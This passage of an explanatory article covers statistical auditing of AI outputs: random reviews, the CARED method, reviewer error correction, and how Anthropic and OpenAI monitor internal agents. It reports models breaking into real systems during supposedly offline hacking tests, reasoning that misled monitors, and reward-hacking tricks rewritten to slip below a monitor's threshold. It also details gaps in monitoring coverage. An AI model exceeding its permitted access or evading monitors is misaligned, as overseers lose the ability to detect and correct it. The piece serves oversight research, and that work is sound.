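where n is the number of labels the team can afford, N is the number of outputs, and τ says how far to trust the score. The last row of the table is this formula with τ = 0.5, and it nearly matches the best division although half of its probabilities come from the bad one. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn from the data how strongly the probabilities should follow the uncertainty scores.

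Predictions can also enter the estimate itself. If f_i is a model's estimate of the probability that output i deserves attention, the total becomes

$$\hat R=\sum_{\text{all } i} f_i+\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The first sum is the model's estimate, and the second uses the reviews to correct it. Suppose the predictions for the 9,800 outputs add up to 60. The predictions for the 100 random outputs add up to 0.6, and one of those outputs deserves attention. The corrected estimate is 60 + 98 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 99. When every output is equally likely to be selected, this method is prediction-powered inference.

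Good predictions narrow the interval because only the differences y_i − f_i add noise, but the gain can be small for rare cases. In the example above, even perfect knowledge of the two groups' rates (10% and 0.2%) would reduce the typical error of an evenly spread sample only from 98 to 94. Predictions also don't help with the kind of miss a team most wants to count, a dangerous transcript to which a judge gave a probability near zero, because the difference is then nearly 1.

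Many of these methods also compute intervals from a bell curve, which works well only when the sample contains enough findings. With one finding in 100 reviews, the usual formula gives a range from −93 to 289, but the upper limit should be about 530. With no findings, it gives a range of zero width. Exact limits like those in the first table are a better choice for a team with few findings.

### Accepting outputs under a random audit

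Random reviews can do more than estimate how many errors got through, because a program can adjust its own threshold in response to them. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, published in October 2026, use this to decide which labels from a model an expert doesn't need to check. Their task is naming the type of each cell in an image of tissue, and they call the method CARED. It handles the cells in batches of about 500:

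1. For each cell, a model scores every possible type, and the program keeps the types whose scores are high enough. These form the cell's prediction set.
2. The program draws 10% of the batch at random, and an expert labels those cells.
3. Among the other cells, those with at most one type in their set get an automatic label. The rest wait for an expert, with the set as a list of candidates.
4. The program compares the audited labels with the prediction sets and adjusts the threshold for each type before the next batch.

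The adjustment for type k is

$$\alpha_{k,t+1}=\alpha_{k,t}+\gamma_k\sum_{x\in A_{k,t}}\bigl(\alpha-\text{err}(x)\bigr).$$

Here α is the target error rate (0.1 in the main tests), A_{k,t} is the group of audited cells of that type in batch t, γ_k is a step size, and err(x) is 1 if the set left out the true type. Suppose the audit includes five cells of one type, and the sets for two of them left that type out. The sum is 5 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the level falls from 0.100 to 0.085. The program then includes that type in more sets and accepts fewer labels without review.

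Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, automatic labels are wrong for at most a share α of the unaudited cells of each type. The result holds even when later batches differ from earlier ones, which matters because tissue changes from one region to the next. They assume that batch sizes stay within limits, that every type keeps appearing, that the program fixes its scores before it draws the audit, and that the draw is uniform. They also assume that the expert's label is correct.

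The savings varied widely. On lung tissue, up to 70% of the cells got a label without expert review, leaving 10% for the audit and about 20% waiting with a list of candidates. On pancreas tissue, almost none of the hormone-producing cells, which made up 2% of the total, got an automatic label because the model was unreliable on them. Most of these tests used gene measurements in place of an expert. A smaller test used 1,374 labels made by a trained annotator in 37 rounds, and there too the error stayed close to the target. Calibrating once, on ten batches, gave error rates that varied widely around 10% between runs.

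Auditing 1% of the cells also brought the error toward the target, but more slowly. The part of the error due to sampling is proportional to the square root of (1 − p)/(pN), where p is the audited share and N is the number of cells, so it is about 3.3 times as large at 1% as at 10%.

The method's guarantee limits errors as a share of all unaudited cells, not just those with accepted labels. If the program labels 20 of every 100 unaudited cells, 10 of those 20 labels could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only in the long run and doesn't limit the error after a given number of batches.

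For transcripts, the two types would be "deserves attention" and "doesn't". An α of 0.1 for the first type would mean that the program wrongly clears at most a tenth of the transcripts deserving attention that it handles. A review team would probably want that guarantee, but the program learns the threshold from audited transcripts that deserve attention, and 20 random reviews a week at a base rate of 0.1% would find about one every 50 weeks.

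### What reviewers get wrong

All these estimates depend on the reviewers' verdicts, and often there is nothing more reliable to check those verdicts against. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose recovery nobody can observe because of a treatment decision. It evaluates predictions separately on cases with a known outcome and on cases where experts can only offer an informed guess. A review team can similarly separate the cases it can verify from those that rest on judgment. For example, a reviewer can check a log to see whether an agent faked a tool result, but has to judge whether the agent took an unreasonable risk.

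Annotators in the *Signals* study had an agreement of 0.477, which suggests that experts differ on such judgments. If a strict expert reads the top of the list and a lenient one reads the random share, the list will seem to miss more than it does. Each expert should therefore get a random mix of outputs from both.

Reviewers are also most likely to miss something in the random share. Psychologists have found that people searching images overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After reading 80 ordinary transcripts in a row, a reviewer expects another ordinary one and is probably tired. If reviewers always read the random share last, fatigue lowers the estimate of what the list missed. A team can spread the random picks throughout the session and check whether reviewers report fewer findings toward the end.

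Displayed scores cause a similar bias. A reviewer who sees a risk score of 1 out of 10 has a reason to skim, so errors by the judge go uncorrected in the sample that should reveal them. In the demonstration interface for CARED, the expert sees the model's label on each audited cell and changes the label if it is wrong. An expert who lets doubtful labels stand would make the model look more accurate than it is, and the program would then accept too many labels. Hiding the score and the source of the output until the reviewer gives a verdict takes no extra review time.

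The text of a transcript can also mislead reviewers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from various points, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In a later test, one of its automated monitors made the same mistake, concluding from Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

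### Correcting for known error rates

A team can measure how often its reviewers miss problems by planting transcripts with known problems among the ordinary ones. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted transcripts, their sensitivity, the share of problem transcripts they catch, is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. Planting many transcripts makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes problems more common, so reviewers may be more alert than usual.

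Another way to estimate misses is to have two people read the same outputs independently. Suppose one finds 12 deserving outputs, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reader found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first catches about 80% of deserving outputs. The total is then about 12/0.8 = 15, one more than the 14 that the two found between them. This assumes that their misses are unrelated. If some cases are so subtle that both readers miss them, the true total is higher.

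The team also needs the specificity, the share of undeserving outputs that reviewers correctly pass over. If p is the true share of deserving outputs, the share that reviewers mark is sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{\text{marked share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Suppose reviewers mark 20 of 1,000 random outputs from below the cutoff, or 2%.

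| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Estimated number among 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 196 |
| 80% | 99.5% | 1.9% | 185 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.7% | 166 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.3% | 124 |
| 80% | 98% | 0% | 0 |

Here too, when harmful outputs are rare, a reviewer's specificity matters far more than their sensitivity. If a reviewer wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs, those errors alone would be enough to explain the whole 2%. Similarly, a reviewer with 99% specificity would wrongly mark about one in 100 harmless outputs, which would be enough to explain the single finding in 100 reviews that gave the estimate of 98.

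False findings take little work to remove, because a second expert has to read only the 20 marked outputs and not the other 980. Each finding in the random share represents many unread outputs, so it is more important to recheck than a finding from the top of the list.

### Losses that multiply

A transcript that deserves review gets a correct verdict only if no stage misses it. If a monitor flags 90% of these transcripts, a filter for false alarms keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 70% of the ones they then read, the system catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. It misses about half, even though no single stage misses more than 30% of those that reach it.

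Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate comes from cases that passed the previous stage. If a team instead tests each stage separately on the same 100 cases and gets the same three rates, the share that would pass all three could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the stages' misses overlap.

It is therefore safer to measure the stages together, by planting test cases at the start and counting how many become confirmed findings. If a team plants 50 transcripts, the monitor might flag 45, the filter might keep 36 of those, and the reviewers might recognize 25. The catch rate is then 50%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%, and the team can see which stage missed each of the other 25. Planted cases measure the catch rate only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant, so they can't replace the randomly selected share of reviews.

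### What AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have language models read transcripts of the companies' internal agents and flag suspicious ones for people to review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the research organization GovAI, examines what the two companies have published about this monitoring. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about it. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do.

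Anthropic reports how many of these attacks the monitor flags, but not how many survive the later filters and reach a person. In the example, this would be like reporting the 0.9 but not the 0.8 or the 0.7. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. By the two-reader calculation, this complete overlap would mean that the monitor misses nothing, but GovAI points out that the result is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

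GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. Its fifth recommendation is that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. If they do, multiplying the second and third figures gives the share of attacks caught in monitored traffic.

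How closely an output resembles known problems greatly affects whether a monitor catches it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of the monitor that Anthropic uses during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of known tricks for earning a reward without doing the task properly. When a model rewrote the detected tricks after reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold, though Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hostile. The paper also notes that Anthropic admits it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages, and that it sometimes changes a filter without checking the effect on recall.

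Coverage comes before any of these stages. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, yet, as Charnock and colleagues report, its reasoning monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It has since extended its monitoring requirements to such tests. At Anthropic, one of the two monitors reads only a sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report for February to July, lists these rates:

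| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Weight of one random finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | unknown |

If the sampling is random, the first two rates are known probabilities, and the company could use them to estimate how many problems the monitor would have flagged in the work it didn't sample. The company can't do this for the last row, because nobody knows the true probability. A long task is also more likely to be sampled than the rates suggest. If the 0.2% applies to each request separately, the monitor reads at least one request from 18% of tasks with 100 requests and 86% of tasks with 1,000.

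According to the same commentary, a second stage then filters out false positives, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic with the 0.2% rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated August 31, says that the company has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the rates may have changed.

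A stage can also fail completely without affecting any measure of the monitor's accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging of flags for outside contractors. As a result, reviewers received no flags from about 133 million exchanges.

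Delays in detection are also hard to see from a catch rate. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest of the three hacking incidents Anthropic first disclosed went undetected for about three months, and the company began searching its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that its first search of about 141,000 had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026.

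Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is limited evidence that the search catches most such incidents, since a search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four 5% of the time. Random reviews can't rule out a large number of missed cases at this scale either. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped and found nothing, there could still be as many as 1.4 million cases among them. Planting altered copies of the known incidents before the first stage would be a better test.
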